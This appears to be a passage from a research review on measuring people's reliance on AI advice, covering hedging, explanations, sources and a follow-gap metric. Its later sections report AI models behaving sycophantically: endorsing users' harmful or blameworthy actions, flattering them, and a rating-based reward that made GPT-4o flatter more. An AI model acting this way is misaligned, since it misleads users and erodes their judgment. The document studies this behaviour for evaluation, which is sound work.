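*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tend to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation is predictable. If an evaluator finds that confidence has no effect on average, the reason may be that confidence attracts some users and puts off others.

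### Hedged wording from language models

Research on earlier models suggests that they sounded confident even when they were unlikely to be right, which would make a confident tone more harmful. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. It also cites a 2025 finding that models use few hedges (phrases such as "possibly" that soften a claim).

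*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence reduced the gap between people's confidence and the model's.

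How a model words a hedge can affect whether people follow its answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which people answered questions with the help of AI search results. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it, and their own answers became more accurate. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act. The hedges weren't linked to whether the model's answer was correct, so people seem to have benefited from being more careful in general.

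Hedging makes people less likely to accept a model's answer even when it is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI system hedged when its measured uncertainty was high, and 69% of its hedges were on errors. Hedging reduced acceptance of those errors from 57% to 41%, and reduced acceptance of the correct answers it hedged from 87% to 49%.

For every 100 hedges, people would accept about 11 fewer wrong answers (69 × 0.158) and about 11 fewer right ones (31 × 0.37), so on these figures the hedging had no net benefit. The differences weren't statistically reliable, but the calculation shows why evaluators need to test hedges on right answers as well as wrong ones.

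A more detailed display of uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, but some people also saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on each uncertain word. Shading made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere, perhaps because they felt it had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy.

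Keeping the answers identical was a good choice because it rules out better or worse advice as the cause of the differences. But each level of detail also had its own design (a bar, a diagram or coloured words), so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from that of design.

### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually explain their answers and often add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both features with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Each person saw eight of Theta's answers, covering every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

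| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its correct ones. This is mostly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. The comparisons down each column are more informative than the individual percentages.

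Explanations made people agree more with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question (28% with an explanation and 71% without, when Theta was right and gave no sources). An evaluator who rewards assistants for explaining themselves could therefore be rewarding them for influencing people who are less likely to ask questions.

Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. But when Theta gave both an explanation and sources, as many real assistants do, people still agreed with 77% of its wrong answers.

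Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked on one got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people click more.

Theta's sources were also mostly accurate and relevant, which is not always true of sources from real assistants. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support, and according to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references even if the references are irrelevant or made up. Kim's results show that good sources can help, but not that links help regardless of their quality.

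Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. In one example of a contradiction, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half.

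This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and the questions they went with may have been easier for other reasons. A better test would be to show all participants the same wrong answer, with a contradiction inserted for half of them.

### How to isolate each effect

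An evaluator can measure the effects of precision and confidence separately by writing four versions of the same answer, for example to the homeowner's question about what a new boiler will cost.

| | Sounds sure | Sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Round number** | "A new boiler will cost £3,000 with fitting. I'm sure of that." | "A new boiler will cost £3,000 with fitting. I'm not sure of that." |
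| **Exact number** | "A new boiler will cost £2,985 with fitting. I'm sure of that." | "A new boiler will cost £2,985 with fitting. I'm not sure of that." |

The evaluator can then run a judge-advisor experiment and show each participant one version at random. Since £2,985 is slightly lower than £3,000 as well as more exact, half of the participants who get an exact number should see £3,015 instead.

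Suppose, using invented figures, that the average weight of advice is 0.45 for the round, sure answer, 0.55 for the exact, sure one, and 0.35 for both unsure answers. Sounding sure adds 0.15 on average. Precision adds 0.10 when the assistant sounds sure and nothing when it doesn't, so its average effect of 0.05 is misleading. An evaluator who tested only the round, unsure answer and the exact, sure one would find a difference of 0.20 but couldn't tell whether confidence, precision, or the combination caused it.

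When an evaluator compares a confident version of the advice with a less confident one, everything else should stay the same, including the reasons, length, links, tone and name of the adviser. If the confident version is also friendlier, the evaluator can't tell which change had the effect. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a less warm one when its answer was wrong, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion.

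The evaluator should also repeat the test with wrong advice, for example by changing £3,000 to £6,000 and £2,985 to £5,985. Each version should appear equally often with right and wrong figures. Otherwise, if the confident answers are mostly the right ones, people may follow them because they are more plausible. To test whether an assistant's real hedges help its users, the evaluator should instead keep the hedges wherever the assistant would put them.

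Other features need their own comparisons:

- **A range.** Add "There's a 90% chance that it will be between £2,400 and £3,900" to the round answer, and compare it with an answer that has an equally long sentence about something neutral.
- **Concrete steps.** Compare an answer that includes steps with one that uses the same number of words for background information.
- **Fit to the person.** Mention the homeowner's single bathroom in one version without changing the recommendation. If the recommendation changes as well, people may follow it more because it is better advice.
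- **Sources.** Compare no link, a link that supports the figure and a link that doesn't.

Participants shouldn't learn the true cost until the end, unless users would normally get such quick feedback. The effect that Gaertig and Simmons found was about the size of the difference between 33% of people following one version and 36% following another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the evaluator needs roughly 3,900 people per version if each person makes one choice, and fewer if each person answers several questions.

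Fixed answers make these comparisons possible, but they may understate the influence of a real assistant. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot were substantially more persuasive than a line of text stating its answer. An evaluator could therefore follow the fixed-text experiment with one in which people can reply, and check the transcripts to confirm that the assistant kept to its assigned figure and level of confidence.

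## Testing whether people follow good advice more than bad advice

Experiments that vary an assistant's wording show what makes people follow its advice. Repeating them with wrong advice shows whether people follow the assistant more when it is right, which is more useful to know.

### Why total uptake is not enough

Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 homeowners whether to repair or replace an old boiler, and its advice always differs from what the homeowner had in mind. The advice is right 80% of the time, and homeowners follow it 70% of the time. They might be following 80% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70), or 70% of each, which would mean they can't tell right advice from wrong. The overall rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, and an average weight of advice, such as the 0.39 in the meta-analysis, may not either.

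The follow gap reveals it:

follow gap = r − w

r is how often people follow right advice, and w is how often they follow wrong advice. The gap, r − w, is 50 points in the first case and zero in the second. A negative gap would mean that people find the assistant's mistakes more convincing than its correct answers. An assistant that sounds surer of everything may raise r and w by the same amount, so people follow its advice more often but the gap doesn't change.

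### Setting up the test

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use a judge-advisor experiment and count only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, so that people who already agreed with it are left out. On a question with two options, r is then the share of people with a wrong first answer who switch to the right answer after seeing the advice, and w is the share with a right first answer who switch to the wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether an AI talked someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

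Asking people to answer before they see the advice may make them more careful, as Bo, Wan and Anderson acknowledge about their own experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). An evaluator can avoid this by estimating the unaided answers from a control group that gets no advice, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for data without first answers. If 40% of the control group would replace the boiler, and 70% of those advised to replace it would, the advice has raised the share by 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, a rate of 50%.

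Two rules in that method can distort the average. It counts movement away from the advice as zero, which makes people look more compliant than they are. It also records a zero for questions where the whole control group already agreed with the AI, even though there was nobody left to persuade. Dropping those questions would be better.

Evaluators should randomly assign each person right or wrong advice on each question. Assistants tend to make mistakes on hard questions, where people are also less sure of themselves, so a difference in how often people follow right and wrong advice could come from the questions instead of the advice. Evaluators could invent wrong answers, but these may be easier or harder to spot than real mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to collect a real right answer and a real wrong answer to each question, from different models if necessary, and show each person one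 at random.

### From following to accuracy

The follow gap doesn't show whether people end up better off. That also depends on the AI's accuracy (a) and people's unaided accuracy (u):

final accuracy = a[r + (1 − r)u] + (1 − a)(1 − w)u

When the advice is right, people end up right if they adopt it or would have been right without it. When the advice is wrong, they end up right only if they rely on themselves and would have been right without it. The table applies the formula to four invented groups who would each be right half the time without advice.

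| Group | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Follow gap | Final accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Final accuracy if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Follows at random | 70% | 70% | 0 | 71% | 43% |
| Follows selectively | 80% | 30% | 50 | 79% | 57% |
| Copies everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80% | 40% |

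People who always copy a good adviser do very well, even though their follow gap is zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this as compliance rather than appropriate reliance. That seems a little harsh, since copying is the best policy in the table when the AI is right 80% of the time. But copying gives people no protection if the adviser gets worse or if they ask about something it handles badly. Evaluators should therefore report both the gap and the final accuracy.

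The formula assumes that people's unaided accuracy is the same on questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong. It also assumes that people who follow the advice are as likely to know the answer as people who don't. Recording people's first answers removes the need for the second assumption, because r then covers only people who were wrong and w only people who were right. If people and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong, the AI will help less and harm less than the formula predicts.

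Advice improves accuracy on average if the errors it corrects outnumber those it causes. They are equal when:

a = wu ÷ [wu + r(1 − u)]

This break-even point rises with unaided accuracy, because people who know more have more right answers to lose.

### How often people follow a chatbot that is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people follow good advice more than bad advice in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

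In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong, a gap of 13 points. People with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, while people without access solved 45.8%. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

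These follow rates include people who would have given the same answer anyway. There were probably many of them, since the chatbot's wrong answer to each puzzle was the intuitive one.

Comparing accuracy with the control group's gives different estimates of r and w. Access to right answers raised accuracy by 25.2 points out of a possible 54.2, so r is 46%. Wrong answers lowered it by 14.3 points out of a possible 45.8, so w is 31%. The gap is 15 points. Both rates are much lower than the earlier ones, partly because they include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

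Access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong, so average accuracy would stay the same if the chatbot were right 14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3) = 36% of the time. (The paper's abstract rounds the gain and loss to 25 and 15, which would give 37.5%.) So a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have raised people's average accuracy.

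Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but they accept that deferring to a system that performs better can be the best choice. By their figures, if people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5 = 67%, compared with 46% on their own. Copying every answer would give them 90%, so they would lose more accuracy by consulting the chatbot too rarely than by trusting it too much.

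The case for deference is weaker when each error the chatbot causes does more harm than each error it prevents. If it does ten times as much harm, as might happen with advice to stop taking a medicine, the break-even accuracy rises from 36% to 143 ÷ (143 + 25.2) = 85%. People also need some idea of how reliable the adviser is on the type of question they are asking. These participants had only their general impression of chatbots, and they repeated four out of five of the wrong answers they received.

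The experiments also show why the independence assumption matters. Across all three, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, 73.2% gave its answer, 19.7% rejected its answer and were correct, and 7.1% rejected its answer but were still wrong. Those who rejected its answer were right about 74% of the time (19.7 ÷ 26.8), far more often than people without a chatbot in the first experiment. Most of them presumably knew the answer. An evaluator who put 79.8% into the formula as w would underestimate how well people did.

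The gap also varies with the people and the setting. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, people with only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones (72.3% against 67.4%), while people with no time limit followed right answers more often (80.3% against 74.6%). The difference between these groups could be due to chance, but an evaluator should still test people who resemble the assistant's users and give them as much time as users normally have.

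### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, which is often wise when they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of them correctly, so the accuracy figures don't show how often people should expect AI to mislead them.

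In one experiment with 310 people, being able to consult the AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. In another with 812 people, among those with no money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. The drop in "I don't know" answers was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, from 35% to 1%.

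Sensible delegation could still explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the advice was usually wrong. Whether it was reasonable to defer depends on what participants could have known. They had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI, and many had probably found chatbots reliable about films before.

The results are evidence that people rarely notice when an AI has no basis for its answer, and that a wrong answer can make them much more confident. They can't be used to measure a follow gap, because almost none of the advice was right. Repeating the experiments with right answers to half of the questions would make that possible.

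Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the experiment with 812 people, payment reduced average requests for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, and raised accuracy among people with the AI from 10% to 17%. It barely changed how often they said "I don't know" (1% without payment and 2% with it). Paid participants lost an average of about 6 cents per question with the AI and about 1 cent without the AI.

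In the next experiment, people got a reminder of the payment before every question. This time payment raised "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with the AI, still far below the 41% among paid people without it. Payment made people more careful about the AI's answers, but most still chose a doubtful answer over saying they didn't know.

### Moral advice

Measuring a follow gap requires both right and wrong advice, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. On such questions, an evaluator can still test whether people are equally ready to follow contradictory advice.

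Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether its advice influences people's moral judgments (*The moral authority of ChatGPT*). They asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed people one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. People's judgments shifted towards the answer they had read, both when the choice was whether to push a stranger off a bridge and when it was whether to divert the trolley towards one person.

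When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgments participants thought they would have made on their own also leaned towards the advice they had read. Asking people whether advice influenced them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

The analysis included only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't identify both the adviser and its recommendation afterwards. People who skimmed the advice were probably more likely to fail this check, so the effect on everyone who saw the advice may have been smaller.

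In the later experiment by Krügel and colleagues with 1,269 people, adding reasons to the advice made no reliable difference, but people rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it included them (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6). An evaluator who relied on plausibility ratings would have expected the reasoned advice to have more effect.

The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that people accept advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. This is possible, but the experiment didn't test it. The reasons given with the advice may also have added little because most people can think of the main arguments about the trolley problem themselves. By the time of this paper, ChatGPT no longer took sides on the problem, so the results are more useful as evidence about people than about current assistants.

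To test whether good moral reasoning persuades people more than poor reasoning, an evaluator could measure a follow gap using the MoReBench cases for which experts wrote both kinds. Each participant would read either a good or a poor argument for the same decision, chosen at random. The gap would be the share of people persuaded by the good argument minus the share persuaded by the poor one. If it were close to zero, better moral reasoning in an assistant's answers would do little to improve its users' decisions.

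### Other measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers usually say that people rely on AI appropriately if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues measure how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. These rates correspond to r and 1 − w, so the follow gap is their sum minus one. Reporting both rates is more informative than reporting the gap alone. A group that follows 95% of right advice and 75% of wrong advice has the same 20-point gap as a group that follows 25% and 5%, but the first probably follows too much advice and the second too little.

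Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people follow right advice (r) by the rate at which they follow wrong advice (w), instead of subtracting w from r. The ratio can overrate people who ignore most advice, since someone who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice gets the same ratio as someone who follows 80% and 40%. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, some studies measure neither rate and check only whether people do better with AI than without it. This comparison can't show whether people judged the advice well or just followed a good adviser more often.

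Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of reliance confuses how often people follow the AI with whether they follow it on the right questions. They compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows how reliable the AI and the person are in each situation.

For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 questions about appliances, but on only 30% of the 40 about local tradespeople. The best policy is to follow the AI on appliances and ignore it on tradespeople, which gives 54 + 28 = 82 right answers. Even this policy accepts 6 wrong recommendations and rejects 12 right ones. Its follow gap is 54 ÷ 66 − 6 ÷ 34, or 64 points, and nobody with the same information could expect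 to do better.

Now suppose a real user follows the AI on half of the questions of each type and gets 50 right. Someone who followed it equally often, but on the 50 questions where doing so helps most, would get 74 right. The user therefore loses 8 correct answers (82 − 74) by following the AI too rarely and 24 (74 − 50) by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express both as a share of what the best policy gains over always trusting the AI or always trusting oneself.

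Separating the two losses is useful because they need different remedies. Telling users how accurate the AI is might help with the first, whereas the second requires helping them judge individual answers. But to separate them, an evaluator has to know how the AI's accuracy varies with things the user can see. That is feasible for thousands of similar forecasts, but hardly for advice about whether to resign. For most advice, it is more practical to report r, w, unaided accuracy and final accuracy.

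### Interventions that widen the gap, or only lower uptake

Bo and colleagues tested three ways of changing GPT-4o's advice. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. Some saw the plain advice, and others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from the reasoning. For the jars, the figures below count people as following the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

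| Advice | Logic: follows right, wrong | Logic: gap | Jars: follows right, wrong | Jars: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66%, 56% | 10 | 80%, 61% | 19 |
| Disclaimer | 71%, 44% | 27 | 74%, 53% | 21 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52%, 38% | 14 | 80%, 58% | 22 |
| Final answer removed | 58%, 37% | 21 | 45%, 45% | 0 |

The disclaimer was the only change that reliably improved Bo and colleagues' ratio, and only on the logic questions. This evidence is fairly weak, because they ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons and used only two logic questions. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer. Highlighting made people less willing to follow wrong advice on the logic questions, but it seems to have made them almost equally less willing to follow right advice. Removing the final answer from the advice about the jars made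 people follow both right and wrong advice less, with no gap between the two.

Giving people more information can make them follow both right and wrong advice more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. Some people saw only its verdict. Others also saw an explanation and separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. The extra information raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, and wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed, going from about 12 points to 13.

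The fuller display raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was right, though people would have reached 75% by copying GPT-5.1 every time. If GPT-5.1 had been right for only 25% of the cars and people had behaved the same way, the display would have lowered accuracy from 50% to 46%. An evaluator who looked only at final accuracy could conclude that the display helped people judge the advice, when it mostly made them more likely to follow it.

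People followed the advice more when they could see that the photographs and details supported the same verdict, but seeing a disagreement made no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the two agreed. In real use it probably would be, so trusting agreement may be more sensible than this experiment suggests.

The effect of explanations varies between studies. According to Mishra and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues found that showing people which features had influenced the AI made them follow more right advice but no more wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people follow more right advice than feature-based explanations did, but also made them worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who got no explanation.

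The largest apparent improvement comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. Those in this group who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 92.2% of the time and its wrong ones 57.7% of the time, a gap of 34.5 points. Without payment and feedback, the rates were 87.6% and 80.0%, a gap of 7.6 points.

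Much of this difference may come from people solving the puzzles better rather than judging the chatbot better. All participants also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64.2% got it right with payment and feedback, compared with 42.4% without. Someone who can solve a puzzle alone will agree with the chatbot's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, whatever they think of the chatbot.

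Based on these unaided scores, the estimated rates at which the chatbot changed people's answers are r = 47% and w = 29% with payment and feedback, and r = 45% and w = 28% without. In both groups, r exceeds w by about 18 points. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single unaided puzzle per person, but the chatbot seems to have influenced the two groups about equally. The paid group did so much better alone that the chatbot would have had to be right about 53% of the time to improve their accuracy, compared with 31% for the other group.

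## Telling good advice from persuasive or pleasing advice

To measure a follow gap, an evaluator needs questions with known answers and examples of wrong advice. Companies and researchers often use easier measures instead. They count thumbs-up ratings, ask people whether they would come back, ask them to choose between two answers, measure how far a conversation shifts their opinions, or have another model grade the text. Good advice tends to score well on all of these, but so does advice that is merely pleasing, long or forceful.

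### What people reward when they rate advice

Suppose a man skipped his brother's wedding over an argument about money, and asks an assistant whether he was wrong. He will probably enjoy reading "You were right to protect yourself" more than "You owe him an apology". If he rates the answer straight away, his rating partly measures how much he enjoyed reading it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the poster in every dispute used. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. In the third experiment, people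 discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The table shows how much an endorsing reply raised or lowered people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with a disapproving one.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
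| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the imagined disputes, participants rated the endorsing replies as better even though those replies contradicted a clear majority of voters. Asking participants about fairness wouldn't have helped, because they often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

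The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral reply (people often read neutral replies as approval), so disapproval may have caused part of each difference by making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeing model with an impartial one in an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the agreeing model didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise, but the result suggests that the disapproving replies caused some of the difference Cheng's team found.

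Users' willingness to return is also a flawed measure of advice quality, because good advice can leave them needing less help. A physiotherapist who cures a patient's bad back loses that patient. Similarly, a man who has fallen out with his brother may use an assistant less if it helps them make up than if it keeps him angry.

Preference votes favour agreement too. Ibrahim's team had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one agreeing, one impartial and one challenging, then choose the one they most wanted to continue with. The agreeing version won 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing datasets of preferences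 between models' answers also reward sycophancy.

Raters with no stake in the decision have less reason to want flattery, but they still judge advice by how it looks. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. This is good evidence that people find the model's advice impressive, but weaker evidence that the advice is better, since the lay raters in Kilov's first experiment saw no advantage in professional philosophers' answers.

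Asking people to rate comfort and usefulness separately is a partial remedy. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 391 people, the agreeing model scored much higher than the impartial one on validation (by 0.73 standard deviations) but about the same on practical information and new perspectives. A single overall rating would have combined these measures. Separate ratings still miss problems that people don't notice. In a longer experiment by the same team, the agreeing model's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, yet people found those conversations more helpful.

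### When ratings become a training signal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

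OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response. None of the company's release tests measured sycophancy.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it had the same bias as the training. If ratings reward flattery, a model trained on them will flatter more, and the flattery will then look like an improvement in a trial based on ratings. OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, and ratings can help an evaluator find bad answers, but they are much less useful for choosing between a helpful answer and a pleasing one.

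Ratings given later may be better. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for ones that could weaken people's own judgment, for example because Claude confirmed a doubtful belief, ruled on who was right, or wrote a personal message for the user to send. Severe cases were rare. About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, most often through sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know, such as what an ex-partner is thinking.

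In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Anthropic's researchers found that people gave a thumbs-up to the potentially harmful conversations more often than to conversations in general. The rate was lower than in general when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's moral verdict or sent a message it had written. But people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they hadn't found out that the belief was false.

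The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because one of the signs the researchers used was an expression of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and people who say this will tend to give a thumbs-down. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation. To find out whether opinions change, an evaluator would have to ask everyone for a second rating, including those with no complaint.

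### How often assistants side with the user

Cheng and colleagues also tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Their main finding is that the models did so 49% more often than humans, which seems to mean percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. The models also endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 forum posts where voters had blamed the poster, and in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions.

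These rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions took a clear position. If 47% of those were endorsements, the model endorsed about 10% of all the harmful actions (0.47 × 1,432 ÷ 6,560), which is well below half but still far too many.

The forum's verdicts are a reasonable standard in some ways. The disputes are real, many people vote, and they read the poster's own account, which probably favours the poster. If they still blame the poster, an assistant that reads the same account should be able to notice the problem. But the voters may share the norms of one online community. Cheng's team got similar results with judgments from paid online workers, which eases this concern, though both groups could share a broader American outlook.

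A bigger limitation is that the researchers used only posts where the voters blamed the poster, so the human endorsement rate is 0% by design and every disagreement with the voters counts as sycophancy. A model that answered at random would endorse 50% of the posters, almost the same as the real average. An evaluator should add posts where voters cleared the poster. A model that endorses 95% of those posters and 51% of the blamed ones distinguishes the two groups but leans towards the user, whereas a model that endorses 51% of both has poor judgment.

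The biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioned the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng objected that online comments may not capture real social life, where people flatter each other too, according to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), which quotes the letter at length. Cheng and colleagues said in a published reply that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. They chose third parties with no stake in the dispute because people often see AI as neutral. They accept that friends might agree with the advice-seeker more or less often than strangers do.

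Meng is right that a comparison with strangers can't show that assistants flatter people more than people's own friends do. But even if friends agreed just as often, that wouldn't make the assistants' advice good. The man who missed the wedding may already have friends who take his side, and he lacks someone who will consider his brother's side.

Anthropic found much less sycophancy in its study of personal guidance. A model grader flagged it in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The two studies' results are compatible because Cheng's team picked many cases in which agreeing with the user was wrong, while most people who ask Claude for guidance haven't done anything wrong. The studies also tested different models.

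Tests that use only one reply may underestimate sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. An evaluator should therefore include a second message in which the user objects without offering new facts, and check whether the advice changes.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

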